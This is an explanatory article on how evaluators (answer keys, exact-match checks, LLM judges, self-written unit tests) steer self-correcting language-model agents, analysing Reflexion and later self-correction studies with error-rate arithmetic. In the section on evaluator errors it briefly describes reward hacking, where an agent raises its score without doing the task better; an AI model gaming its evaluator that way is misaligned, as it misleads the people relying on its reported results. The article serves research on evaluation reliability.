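# How evaluators steer self-improving AI agents: exact-match checks, verbal feedback and wrong lessons

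## How a retry loop works and how its evaluator can err

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task in steps, using tools or acting in an environment, and sees the result of each step before choosing the next. Developers usually improve a model by training it, which adjusts its billions of internal numbers (weights) and takes a lot of computing time. Some agents improve without training, so their weights stay the same. The agent attempts a task, an evaluator judges the attempt, a language model writes a short note on what to do differently, and the agent tries again with the note added to its prompt.

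This cycle is a retry loop, and whatever judges the attempts is its evaluator. The evaluator can be an answer key, a hand-written rule, a suite of software tests, or a language model instructed to grade (an LLM judge). An agent in real use normally doesn't have the true answer, called the "oracle label", so its evaluator is a substitute that is sometimes wrong. If the evaluator rejects a correct answer, the note for the next attempt explains a failure that never happened, and if it accepts a bad answer, the loop stops there.

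### The loop in Reflexion

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, set out an early version that later papers still use as a baseline. It has three parts. An actor does the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a reflection model puts the failure into words. The actor and the reflection model are both language models; the evaluator may be one too. The loop runs like this:

1. The actor attempts the task. The attempt leaves behind a trajectory, the full record of its reasoning, its actions and what it observed.
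2. The evaluator turns the trajectory into a scalar reward, a single number and often just 0 or 1.
3. The reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier notes. It writes a reflection: why the attempt went as it did, and what to do next time.
4. The program adds the reflection to the agent's memory. Memory holds one to three reflections, since the models of the time could take in only so much text, and the oldest drops out when it is full.
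5. The actor starts the task afresh with those reflections in its prompt.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the evaluator passes an attempt or the budget of trials runs out.

The memory held three reflections for question answering and for tasks in a simulated household. It held one for programming, where the actor also saw its previous program and the test results. The question-answering agent gave up on a question after three failures in a row. With GPT-4 and other models of the time, the loop raised scores on most of the benchmarks that Shinn and colleagues tried. They acknowledged that it depends on how well the system can evaluate itself and has no formal guarantee of success.

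### The evaluator's three jobs

Most visibly, the evaluator's score determines when the loop stops. If the evaluator accepts a wrong answer, the agent submits it without any further check. If the evaluator rejects a right answer, the agent starts revising it even though it was correct.

The second job is to say what went wrong. Reflexion's evaluator mostly leaves this to the reflection model, which must explain the score. Other designs combine the two jobs. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, describes a "critic" model that takes a task and an output and returns feedback in any format, from a single yes or no to prose, and a "refine" model that uses the feedback to rewrite the output. In either design, a rejection implies that the attempt contains a mistake. A reflection model given the result "failed" for a correct attempt will look for a mistake, and any it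 finds will be imaginary.

An evaluator can take on a third job, deciding what to store, once an agent keeps material for later tasks. Reflexion's notes serve further trials at the same task. *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents For Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, by Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian, describes agents that keep their own past trajectories in a database and retrieve them as worked examples for new tasks. Performance grew with the number of tasks attempted, but the self-collected examples varied in quality, and quality mattered as well as quantity. If an evaluator decides what enters such a database, a wrong acceptance can affect more than one answer, because the agent can retrieve the faulty trajectory as an example for every similar task.

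An evaluator can be good at one of these jobs and poor at another. For example, a thorough test suite that returns only pass or fail works very well for deciding when to stop retrying, but it gives the agent almost no information about why an attempt failed.

### What a score can convey, and what a critique can

A 0/1 signal marks each attempt as a success or a failure. A graded score, such as seven tests passed out of ten, also ranks attempts, so the agent can see whether a change helped. But two programs can both score seven for unrelated reasons, and the score doesn't show the difference. A written critique can identify the faulty step and propose a fix, which is why Shinn and colleagues call a reflection more informative than a scalar reward. A reflection does give the actor more detail, but the reflection model infers that detail from the trajectory and has no extra information about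 the outcome. A critique that blames the wrong step sounds just as confident as one that blames the right step.

An experiment in *MemDoctor* (2026) shows how little a model learns from being told only that it was wrong. It tested agents that store parts of a long dialogue and answer questions about it later. The researchers took 247 wrong answers for which they knew the stage at fault and asked the model to diagnose itself. In the first round it had no feedback, and it judged a third of the failures to be correct. From the second round on, it was told only that its earlier answers were wrong, which ended its belief that nothing was wrong but left it to guess the cause. It blamed the answering step in about 60% of diagnoses in rounds two to four. Only in the fifth and last round did the earlier step of writing the memory become the most frequent diagnosis, at 44%.

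Finding the step that caused a failure is called the credit assignment problem. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a reward may arrive long after the action that earned it. Suppose an agent misreads a date at step 3 and the booking fails at step 40. The error message describes the failed booking, but the agent needs to learn from the misread date. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the step to find as the earliest one whose error ultimately makes the system fail. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), a single early decision may cause the failure of a trajectory hundreds of steps long, and LLM judges can be unreliable on trajectories of that length.

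Current methods are still not good at finding the step responsible for a failure. The best configuration in *FALAT* (2026), a system built for this task, named the exact step in 46.0% of failures on one set of trajectories and 29.1% on a harder, hand-crafted set. Naming the responsible agent in a multi-agent team was much easier (68.0% and 73.0%), and larger models alone did not reliably close the gap. Some of the shortfall comes from how accuracy is measured. *DeFA* (2026) used some trajectories with several acceptable answers, and it also counted predictions that were within one or three steps. A near miss may be good enough for a person debugging the agent, but it is less clear that it's good enough for a lesson the agent will follow literally.

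Getting the place right does pay. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, had models of 3 to 120 billion parameters write out their reasoning one discrete step at a time, pick the first bad step and resume from just before it. When the part they kept was free of errors, the new attempt was two to four times likelier to come out right than when the first error was still in it. (The reference for "first error" was a consensus of three stronger models, which agreed unanimously only 51% of the time.)

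But locating an error isn't always enough to repair it. In *MemDoctor*, the model located 68% of the errors in which a fact had never entered memory but recovered the right answer in only 30%, presumably because knowing that a fact is missing doesn't supply it. How often a model detects its errors also doesn't reliably predict how often it corrects them. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that a Claude model detected 10% of its errors and GPT-3.5 detected 82%, yet both corrected themselves more often than a stronger DeepSeek model did.

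### Two errors, and two rates that papers confuse

An evaluator can err by accepting a wrong attempt (a false positive) or rejecting a correct one (a false negative). Either error can be accidental, as when a test has the wrong expected output. False positives can also come from reward hacking, where the agent raises its score without doing the task any better.

Reporting the first error, accepting a wrong attempt, as a percentage can cause confusion because there are two ways to calculate it. The false-positive rate divides the number of wrong attempts accepted by the number of *wrong* attempts, while the wrong share among accepted divides it by the number of *accepted* attempts. The false-positive rate is the one to use when choosing an evaluator, because it describes how the evaluator treats bad work. Someone about to use the output needs the wrong share among accepted, which depends just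 as much on how often the agent was right.

Shinn and colleagues use "false positive" for the second quantity, the probability that a program is wrong given that it passed its tests. Statisticians call this the false discovery rate, as does *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026). Some authors reverse the terms. In *CP-Agent* (2026), on competitive programming, a false positive is a correct program that fails a generated test, and Samanta and colleagues use the term for a correct answer that the model flags as faulty. Both treat the check as a way to detect faults, so "positive" means "fault found". Readers comparing numbers across papers therefore have to check which event each number counts.

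### When a retry makes things worse

In this example, 80 of 100 first drafts of a program are correct. A test suite passes 90% of the correct drafts and 60% of the wrong ones. Each draft that fails gets one retry. These retries fix half of the wrong drafts sent back and break a quarter of the correct ones. The second column below shows the same calculation for a suite that passes only 70% of correct drafts.

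| | Tests pass 90% of right drafts | Tests pass 70% of right drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Right drafts accepted | 72 | 56 |
| Right drafts rejected | 8 | 24 |
| Wrong drafts accepted | 12 | 12 |
| Wrong drafts rejected | 8 | 8 |
| Repaired by the retry | 4 | 4 |
| Broken by the retry | 2 | 6 |
| Right at the end | 82 | 78 |

The loop gains two programs with the first suite but loses two with the second, where the agent would have done better to submit its first drafts. The false-positive rate is 60% in both columns, but the share of accepted programs that are wrong is 12 out of 84 (14%) in one and 12 out of 68 (18%) in the other. A paper that reported 14% or 18% as "the false-positive rate" would make the evaluator seem to accept a much smaller share of wrong programs than it does.

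The general condition follows from the last three rows. A retry helps only if

wrong drafts rejected × repair rate > right drafts rejected × breakage rate.

Retrying increases the total number of right answers when (1 − p)(1 − f)r > p·n·b, where p is the share of first drafts that are right, f is the false-positive rate, n is the false-negative rate, r is the repair rate and b is the breakage rate. With the numbers above, the two sides are equal at n = 20%, so a test suite that passes 80% of right drafts leaves the total unchanged.

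*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) weighs the same gains and losses by comparing the share of initially wrong answers that end up right with the share of initially right answers that end up wrong. In the notation here, these are (1 − f)r and n·b. To break even, the first must equal the second times p/(1 − p), which is 3 when 75% of first answers are right and 19 when 95% are. So the better the agent, the harder it is for a retry to help. With the first test suite and an agent that gets 95 drafts right, the retry repairs one program and breaks 2.4 on average. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) makes the same point about current reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) gives an earlier example, in which one correction method would raise a model's accuracy on a task from 50% to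 68.6% and lower another's from 99% to 92.8%.

The condition also bears on a design choice in Reflexion, where Shinn and colleagues preferred false negatives to false positives. They reasoned that an agent may notice that a test is faulty and keep its code, whereas a false positive ends the run. In the 100-draft example the preference is mistaken, because each additional percentage point of false negatives reduces the number of right answers by 0.2, compared with 0.1 for false positives. Their reasoning assumes that retries rarely break right drafts, and in this example the preference would be correct only if retries broke fewer than one in eight of the right drafts sent back.

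Some retry loops make more answers worse than better. On *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials-science questions, five models revised their own answers with no outside check. The revisions worsened 342 answers and improved 233. In 69.6% of the cases where a right answer turned wrong, the model had found a fault that wasn't there. Stricter checking doesn't always help. When Samanta and colleagues flagged an answer only if all nine self-checks called it wrong, the loop left far more right answers alone but missed most of the wrong ones. It still broke a larger share of the right answers than it fixed of the wrong ones.

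Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, show that if every draft is retried repeatedly, the share that is right moves towards r/(r + b), whatever the starting share. In the example that limit is two-thirds, so the number of right drafts would fall from 80 to 70, then to 67.5, and so on. The same fraction gives a stopping rule, because a draft is worth retrying only while the chance that it is already right is below r/(r + b). Drafts that the first suite rejects are worth retrying because only half of them are right, but those that the second suite rejects are not, because three-quarters of them are right.

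Wu and colleagues also forced a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, through five rounds of repair on school maths problems, and its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 11.6%. This was a stress test with a deliberately mismatched prompt. In a favourable set-up, five rounds raised the same model's accuracy from 74.0% to 87.5%, so the collapse should not be read as typical of today's agents. But with those agents too, the evaluator's pass count may not show that retries are making results worse. The second test suite accepts about 21 of its 32 retried drafts, which raises the number of accepted programs from 68 to 89 while the number of correct ones falls from 80 to 78.

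All of this assumes that the repair and breakage rates are known, but in practice they are hard to measure. They depend on the whole set-up, so they can't be looked up for a model. Reitich gave Llama 3.2 a worked solution by a Mistral model on 500 arithmetic problems, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With the roles reversed, Mistral's rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. The rates often can't be calculated from published totals either. Reitich's example is a well-known result in which GPT-4 revised its own answers and went from 191 right out of 200 to 183. Only nine answers were wrong to begin with, so the revision could have repaired anywhere from zero to nine answers and broken from 8 to 17. Even a count of repairs can be misleading. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) found that some apparent repairs were answers that the grading program had failed to read the first time, and that changing the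 prompt format was enough to turn an apparent loss from revising into an apparent gain.

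## Exact-match grading in question answering

The simplest evaluator for a retry loop is exact match. A program compares the agent's answer with a reference answer, ignoring minor differences such as capitalization, and marks it right or wrong. This check almost never accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects right answers that use different words. It also needs the reference answer, which an agent in real use doesn't have.

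### Reflexion on 100 HotPotQA questions

HotPotQA contains about 113,000 questions based on Wikipedia that require reasoning over several documents. Shinn and colleagues ran Reflexion on 100 of them with two kinds of agent. The ReAct agent alternated between written reasoning and Wikipedia searches. The chain-of-thought agent had no search tool, so the researchers supplied the relevant passages with each question and the agent reasoned over them step by step.

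After each attempt, the environment compared the agent's answer with the reference answer, without revealing it, and reported success or failure. The agent reflected on and retried only the questions it had failed, until it succeeded or had failed three times in a row.

| Agent | Model | Accuracy without Reflexion | Accuracy with Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct with search | text-davinci-003 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
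| ReAct with search | GPT-3.5 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| ReAct with search | GPT-4 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Chain of thought with passages | text-davinci-003 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Chain of thought with passages | GPT-3.5 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Chain of thought with passages | GPT-4 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

With GPT-4, each agent answered 12 more questions. Shinn and colleagues made two comparisons to test whether the reflections were responsible. In the first, the agents retried their failed questions without reflections and solved none. This is surprising because the researchers had set the models to vary their output between attempts, which usually produces a few right answers. In the second, the chain-of-thought agent reread its most recent trajectory before retrying, and adding a written reflection raised accuracy by a further 8 points.

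Both versions in the second comparison used the same answer key, so the key can't account for the 8-point gap. But the gap is only eight questions. If reflection solved 14 questions that rereading missed, and missed 6 that rereading solved, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine.

Shinn and colleagues also plotted accuracy over successive trials, and such a curve cannot fall. Once the key marks a question right, the loop never reopens it, so the set of solved questions can only grow. In the notation of the previous section, the false-negative rate n is zero when the key is also the standard of success, and the loss term p·n·b disappears. What remains after k retries is an accuracy of

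p + (1 − p)(1 − (1 − r)^k).

Expected accuracy rises with each retry for any repair rate r above zero, whatever causes the repairs. An agent that starts at 39% and has an 8% chance of repairing a wrong answer on each retry would reach about 52% after three retries. A rising curve is therefore weak evidence that an agent is learning, and the case for reflection in this experiment depends on the two comparisons.

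### The same loop without the answer key

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested what happens when the key is missing. They used the same 100 HotPotQA questions, this time without access to Wikipedia, and two other sets. GSM8K has 1,319 school maths problems in its test set, and they took 1,221 questions from CommonSenseQA, which offers five options for each question. (To save money, they gave GPT-4 only 200 questions from each of these two sets.)

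The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems and answered again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the loop ended as soon as an answer was right according to the answer key. In the other, the model had to review every answer, right or wrong. All figures below are percentages.

| Model and questions | First answer | With key, up to two rounds | No key, one round | No key, two rounds |
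|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotPotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotPotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

Every row shows a gain with the answer key and a loss after two rounds without it, but the losses vary widely. In one round on CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 lost 37.7 points and GPT-4 lost 2.5. GPT-3.5 must have changed almost half of its right answers, and possibly more, to wrong ones. The HotPotQA figures are the least reliable because the set is so small that one point is one question. Huang and colleagues left it out of their closer analysis for that reason.

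The prompt probably caused part of the damage, because it instructed the model to review its answer and "find problems" with it. In one example, a man eats two yogurts a day, and four yogurts cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that he spends $75 in 30 days. In its review, it wrongly identified a mistake and changed the answer to $37.50. On CommonSenseQA, the wrong options often look relevant to the question, so a model instructed to find a problem can easily switch to one of them.

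A better prompt might have done less harm, but Huang and colleagues tried several others on GSM8K and none improved accuracy. They also argued that searching for a prompt that works on a particular benchmark is another way of using outside feedback. They used a later version of GPT-3.5 because an earlier one almost always called its first answer correct.

### How much of the gain comes from the key

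The key protects right answers from revision. It also tells the agent that a particular answer is wrong, which on a multiple-choice question is a large hint. To see how large, Huang and colleagues replaced the model's revisions with random guesses among the options it hadn't yet tried, and kept the key. Four options remain after a wrong first answer, so two guesses find the right one half the time. That takes GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached by reviewing its answers. It takes GPT-4 from 82.0% to 91.0%, well above the 85.5% from its own revisions. Four guesses give 100%. (The formula printed in the paper divides by one option too many, but the reported results match this calculation.)

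The guessing control doesn't apply to GSM8K, where an answer can be any number. GPT-3.5 corrected about a third of its wrong answers there when the answer key was used to identify them, and guessing random numbers wouldn't achieve that in two tries. The models of 2023 could evidently fix some mistakes once they knew which answers were wrong.

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* tested finding and correcting mistakes separately, on tasks such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects. Given the true location of the first mistake, Google's PaLM 2 model restarted from that step and repaired 18% to 44% of its wrong answers, depending on the task. Restarting from a random step repaired 5% to 22%, so in most tasks about half of the benefit came from trying again. Random restarts also made 7% to 16% of right answers wrong. Finding the mistake was harder. GPT-4, the best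 of five models, gave the correct location (or correctly reported no mistake) only 53% of the time. Simulations suggested that a locator would need to be right about 60% to 70% of the time for restarting to help on most tasks.

Feedback can also help by supplying a requirement that the first prompt didn't make clear. Huang and colleagues found this in an earlier experiment that asked a model to write sentences using 20 to 30 given concepts. The prompt didn't clearly say that the model had to use all of them, and the feedback pointed out the missing ones. Stating the requirement clearly in the first prompt gave better results than the revisions had, and revising those better drafts made them worse.

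These findings limit what Reflexion's result on HotPotQA can show, though they don't make it false. Shinn and colleagues disclosed that they used exact match between trials, and their 8-point comparison is fair because both sides used the answer key. It suggests that when an agent is reliably told whether its answer was right, it learns more with a written reflection than with the old trajectory alone. The comparison provides little evidence about an agent that has to judge its own answers. Huang and colleagues also point out that if the correct answer is already known, there seems to be little reason to run the agent.

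They also wanted researchers to count the model calls each method uses. Two rounds of review take five calls, compared with one for a first answer. A simpler way to use extra calls is self-consistency, which samples several answers and takes a majority vote. When they had several copies of a model debate each other's answers, the result was no better than a majority vote over the same number of responses.

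### Tasks that come with an exact check

The objection no longer applies when the task itself supplies a check. Huang and colleagues give the example of a programming problem with unit tests. Another example is ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured input and output grids, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new input. Because the question includes these worked examples, an agent can write its rule as a program, run it on the example inputs and compare every cell of the results with the example outputs.

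Moghe and Chin (2026), in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, built such an agent around DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model, with its extended reasoning switched off. The model solved 15.5% of 400 puzzles when prompted for the output grid directly. In their pipeline, five copies of the model first describe patterns in the puzzle, then five others write candidate programs. The pipeline solved 57.5% with two answers allowed per puzzle.

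The exact check helped mainly by selecting among programs. The program that fitted the examples best was right on 54.75% of puzzles, while a randomly chosen one would have been right on 46.4%. Feedback for a retry added much less. If a program passed at least half of the examples but not all, the model received the failing input with the expected and actual outputs, and could revise the program once. Removing this step lowered accuracy by only 0.75 points, a difference small enough to be chance.

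A second version let the agent ask for new descriptions of the pattern when its program was failing. It solved 67.25% of the puzzles, at about two and a half times the cost. Moghe and Chin attribute this to the fact that revision tends to patch a program built on the wrong idea, while looking at the puzzle again can replace the idea. For 31 of the 45 puzzles that only the second version solved, a winning program came from an agent that had asked for new descriptions.

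Even this check can accept a wrong answer, because a few examples don't always determine the rule. In one puzzle, an arithmetic rule and a geometric rule both fitted every example, but only the geometric one gave the right output for the test. All five programs in the first pipeline used the arithmetic rule, and so did four of the five in the second.

### Right answers that exact match rejects

The most common error in grading against an answer key is rejecting a right answer. One HotPotQA question asks which league Kevin Olekaibe's team plays in, and the key is "NBA G League". In *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (2025), a model answered "NBA Development League", the league's name until 2017. An LLM judge accepted that answer, but exact match would have rejected it. Differences in number format can cause the same error. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable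 yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) gives a probability problem whose key is 448/15625. The checker rejected 0.028672, which is the same number written as a decimal.

*TinyV* (2025) used two language models to re-examine maths answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. The most common causes of wrongful rejection were differences in language, formatting and notation. Some questions also have several valid answers, or an answer in several parts that can come in any order. Sometimes the answer key is wrong or incomplete. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on evaluator errors, describes a study that found 16.4% of a model's supposedly wrong answers were correct.

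Several recent papers measure how often this happens. Most study rule-based checkers, which developers use to reward models during training. These checkers tend to be more lenient than plain string comparison because they can recognise some equivalent expressions. *General-Reasoner* (2025) ran such a checker on 50,000 answers, across many subjects, that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct. *StudyBench* (2026) compared a rule-based checker with a two-stage system that passes every rejected answer to a language model. *Inside-Out* (2025) tested exact match on short factual questions, and people checked a sample of the answers that only an LLM judge had accepted.

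| Source | Answers checked | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| *Checking the Checkers* | Mathematics | 7–14% |
| *Checking the Checkers* | General science | 42–65% |
| *StudyBench* | Parts of 90 multi-part problems | 70% |
| *General-Reasoner* | Many subjects | 78% |
| *Inside-Out* | Factual questions about one relation | about 80% |

The higher figures should be read with some caution, because a language model decided, wholly or partly, which answers were right in the last three rows. *General-Reasoner* also applied a checker designed for maths to subjects such as physics and engineering, and the checker did worst on lists and free text. But the range is real enough, and it seems to depend mostly on how tightly the question specifies the form of the answer.

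Exact match and an LLM judge can give very different scores or nearly identical ones. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025), an LLM judge scored Mixtral 8x7B's answers on HotPotQA 81.9 points higher than exact match did. On *ReCoQA* (2026), a set of property questions with precise answers, the two methods differed by at most 0.31 points across four models. The ReCoQA paper preferred exact match because the judge sometimes rejected a correct list in reverse order and accepted a list of items when the question asked for a count.

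Many researchers now grade HotPotQA with a language model instead. *Long-Context Reasoning Through Proxy-Based Chain-of-Thought Tuning* (2026), for example, uses GPT-5-mini with a prompt that had agreed with human graders 98% of the time in earlier work. A judge that compares an answer with a key has a fairly easy job, but it can still be much worse than a rule. In the study with the probability problem, the rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 of 500 maths answers and wrongly accepted none. The LLM judge wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168, including one response that had left its answer box empty. (The 52 rejections are 10.4% of all the answers. As a share of the right answers, which is what the false-negative rate measures, they must be more.)

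In a retry loop, further attempts may not undo a false rejection, because a checker that rejects one correct answer to a question will often reject the next. *Checking the Checkers* reports a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight attempts at the same problem, though the problem's difficulty may explain part of it.

When the same answer key guides the loop and grades the result, the published score doesn't reflect the harm from false rejections. If the agent gives a correct answer in the wrong words, the key already counts it as a failure, so replacing it with a truly wrong answer doesn't lower the score. If the agent instead happens on the expected wording, the score rises even though the earlier answer was also correct. Some of Reflexion's 12 extra questions may have been gained this way, but the accuracy figures don't show how many.

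### Self-correction since 2023

Models have changed a great deal since GPT-3.5, and researchers have changed their prompts too. The critic prompt in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) tells the model not to assume the answer is right or wrong, and to flag an error only if it can name a specific one. This removes the most obvious fault in the 2023 prompt, which told the model to find problems.

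The general finding has held up, at least for reasoning tasks. In the MatSciBench results from the previous section, models from 2025 still spoiled more answers than they fixed when they had no outside check. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reviews the literature and again calls self-correction limited without external feedback. Weaker models sometimes correct themselves more often than stronger ones, as in the previous section's comparison with DeepSeek, and the paper suggests this is because the errors that stronger models still make are harder to fix.

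Reasoning models often check and revise their work before giving a first answer. Huang and colleagues had asked why a model that can correct itself wouldn't give the right answer first. To some extent reasoning models do, so a separate review has fewer errors to fix.

Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight models to write trick questions for a psychology test. Five were reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a well-known example of such a question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Each new question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and it could not copy a published one. Three language models graded the questions, and a question failed if any of them rejected it.

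The models then reflected on their failed questions and tried again. The average pass rate rose from 23% to 44%, but this score, too, couldn't fall, because only failed questions were retried. Of the 567 retries that failed again, 484 (85.36%) failed for the same kind of reason as before. That figure leaves out the successful retries. Chance alone would have given 74.69%, because a few kinds of failure were so common, so the models repeated their mistakes about 11 percentage points more often than chance predicts.

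As in Reflexion, the models received feedback from graders on which questions had failed, so the study isn't a clean test of self-correction without feedback. The graders agreed only moderately with human judges. Even with this feedback, simply asking for a replacement worked about as well as two of the three kinds of written reflection, while a full explanation of the failure did somewhat better. The reasoning models had no advantage over the others. Based on individual models' pass rates, both groups gained about 22 points on average.

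In one attempt, o4-mini named a rule in its reflection but didn't apply it. The model chose a familiar puzzle about lily pads spreading across a lake and wrongly stated that it wasn't part of the psychology test. On the retry it gave the same justification and produced the same puzzle. Weatherhead and colleagues recommend enforcing such rules from outside the model, for instance with a program that filters out known test questions.

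## Unit tests as the evaluator of code

A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected output. For a function that sorts a list, a test might supply 3, 1, 2 and expect 1, 2, 3. Unlike an exact-match check on a question, which accepts only one wording, a test accepts any program that produces the right output. But a few tests cover only a few inputs, and a faulty program can pass them all. Someone also has to write the tests, and if the agent writes them, some of the expected outputs will be wrong.

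### How Reflexion tests its own code

Shinn and colleagues tested Reflexion, running on GPT-4, on short programming problems from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. Each problem describes a function in plain English, and the agent has to write it in Python. They also translated some of the problems into Rust, a language with a stricter compiler, and collected 40 hard problems from the practice site LeetCode. The agent submits one solution to each problem, which counts as correct if it passes the benchmark's own tests, which the agent never sees.

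Since the agent can't use the hidden tests, it prepares its own:

1. The model reasons about the problem and writes a varied set of tests, each with a description in words.
2. A program tries to parse each test and throws out any that isn't valid code.
3. The program picks up to six of the remaining tests.
4. The agent's draft runs against them. If it passes them all, the agent submits it. If it fails any, the agent reflects and tries again.

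The parsing step removes tests that can't run. It does nothing about tests that run perfectly well and expect the wrong answer.

| Problems | Baseline accuracy | Accuracy with Reflexion | Wrong among programs that passed the agent's tests | Right among programs that failed them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 0.80 | 0.91 | 1.4% | 40% |
| MBPP, Python | 0.80 | 0.77 | 16.3% | 59% |
| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest) | 0.60 | 0.68 | 13% | 37% |
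| MBPP, Rust | 0.71 | 0.75 | 16% | 51% |

On the LeetCode problems, accuracy doubled from 7.5% to 15%, which is a rise from three problems to six.

The last two columns, labelled "FP" and "FN" in the original table, give shares of the programs that passed or failed the agent's tests, so they are not false-positive and false-negative rates. Those rates can be estimated if the table describes the programs the agent finally submitted. In that case, the accuracy totals imply that about 87% of submissions passed the tests on HumanEval and about 73% on MBPP. The HumanEval tests would have accepted about one in seven wrong submissions and rejected about 6% of the right ones. The MBPP tests would have been worse in both directions, accepting roughly half of the wrong submissions, far more than the table's 16.3% suggests, and rejecting a fifth of the right ones.

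### Why the score fell on MBPP

Shinn and colleagues attribute the different results on the two Python benchmarks to wrongly accepted programs (1.4% against 16.3%). Such a false positive ends the loop early, but it can't push the score below the baseline by itself. If the tests accept a wrong first draft, the agent submits the same program it would have submitted without the loop.

The agent can end up below the baseline only by turning correct drafts into wrong ones. Because it revises a draft only after its tests reject it, the damage must start with a false negative, where the tests reject correct code. If the broken revision then passes the tests, this false positive can make the error permanent.

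The Rust results also count against the explanation. On MBPP in Rust, the share of accepted programs that were wrong was also 16%, yet accuracy rose by 4.5 points. MBPP in Python had a high baseline, which left more correct drafts to break, and the largest share of correct programs among those rejected.

Chance may have contributed to the three-point fall, because the baseline and Reflexion runs may have started from different first drafts. It is hard to judge from the paper how much chance mattered, since Shinn and colleagues reported repeated runs for only one programming set-up, a small open model called starchat-beta on HumanEval. Its score varied by about half a point over eight runs. Reflexion did not improve the score (26% with or without it), which the researchers took as a sign that only stronger models can correct themselves this way.

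### Tests without reflection, and reflection without tests

To see which part of the loop mattered, Shinn and colleagues removed one part at a time on the 50 hard Rust problems.

| Agent writes and runs tests | Agent writes reflections | Accuracy | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.60 | 30 |
| No | Yes | 0.52 | 26 |
| Yes | No | 0.60 | 30 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.68 | 34 |

Without tests, the agent couldn't tell when a draft was already right, so it had to go through every round of revision, and some of its edits did harm. In the notation of the first section, this is a loop with a false-negative rate of 100%. With 30 right drafts and 20 wrong ones, the agent would end up with four fewer right drafts if, say, it fixed two of the wrong ones and broke six of the right ones.

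When the agent had tests but wrote no reflections, it saw which tests had failed and went straight to a new draft. The tests and the compiler caught real errors, but the new drafts didn't fix them. Shinn and colleagues concluded that debugging by trial and error, without a written explanation of the failure, doesn't work on harder tasks.

The ablation is consistent with the idea that an agent needs both a reason to stop and an account of what went wrong, but a difference of four problems is too small to establish it. Even if the full loop solved four extra problems and lost none, a result that one-sided would occur by chance one time in eight.

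### Self-written tests with stronger models

In a larger study, *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried four models from 2024, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model wrote a program and ten tests, ran the program on them, and revised it if any test failed, for up to two rounds. In one version the model learned only that its program was wrong. In another it also saw the input, the expected output and the actual output of a failed test.

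Each version ran twice, once with correct tests from the benchmark and once with tests the model wrote. The table below shows the percentage of HumanEval problems solved after two rounds, graded with HumanEval+, an extended set of hidden tests.

| Model | First draft | Correct tests, with details | Own tests, verdict only | Own tests, with details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 92.1 | 86.6 | 85.4 |
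| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0 | 94.5 | 86.6 | 79.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8 | 81.7 | 69.5 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7 | 84.1 | 79.3 | 75.6 |

On HumanEval, every model improved when it repaired its programs using correct tests, but got worse when it used its own tests, because they often gave it wrong feedback.

Chen and colleagues checked the tests against reference solutions. On HumanEval and MBPP, between 91% and 98% of the test inputs were valid, but only 77% to 90% of the expected outputs were right. To write an expected output, the model has to work out what a correct program would return without running one, which is often as hard as writing the program.

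A draft has to pass all ten tests, so a single wrong expected output is enough to reject a correct program. All ten expected outputs were correct for only 44% to 59% of problems. If errors were spread at random, GPT-4o's 90% accuracy per output on HumanEval would leave 34% of its test sets free of errors. The actual figure was 59%, so its errors must cluster on certain problems. More tests catch more faulty programs, but they also add chances for a wrong expected output.

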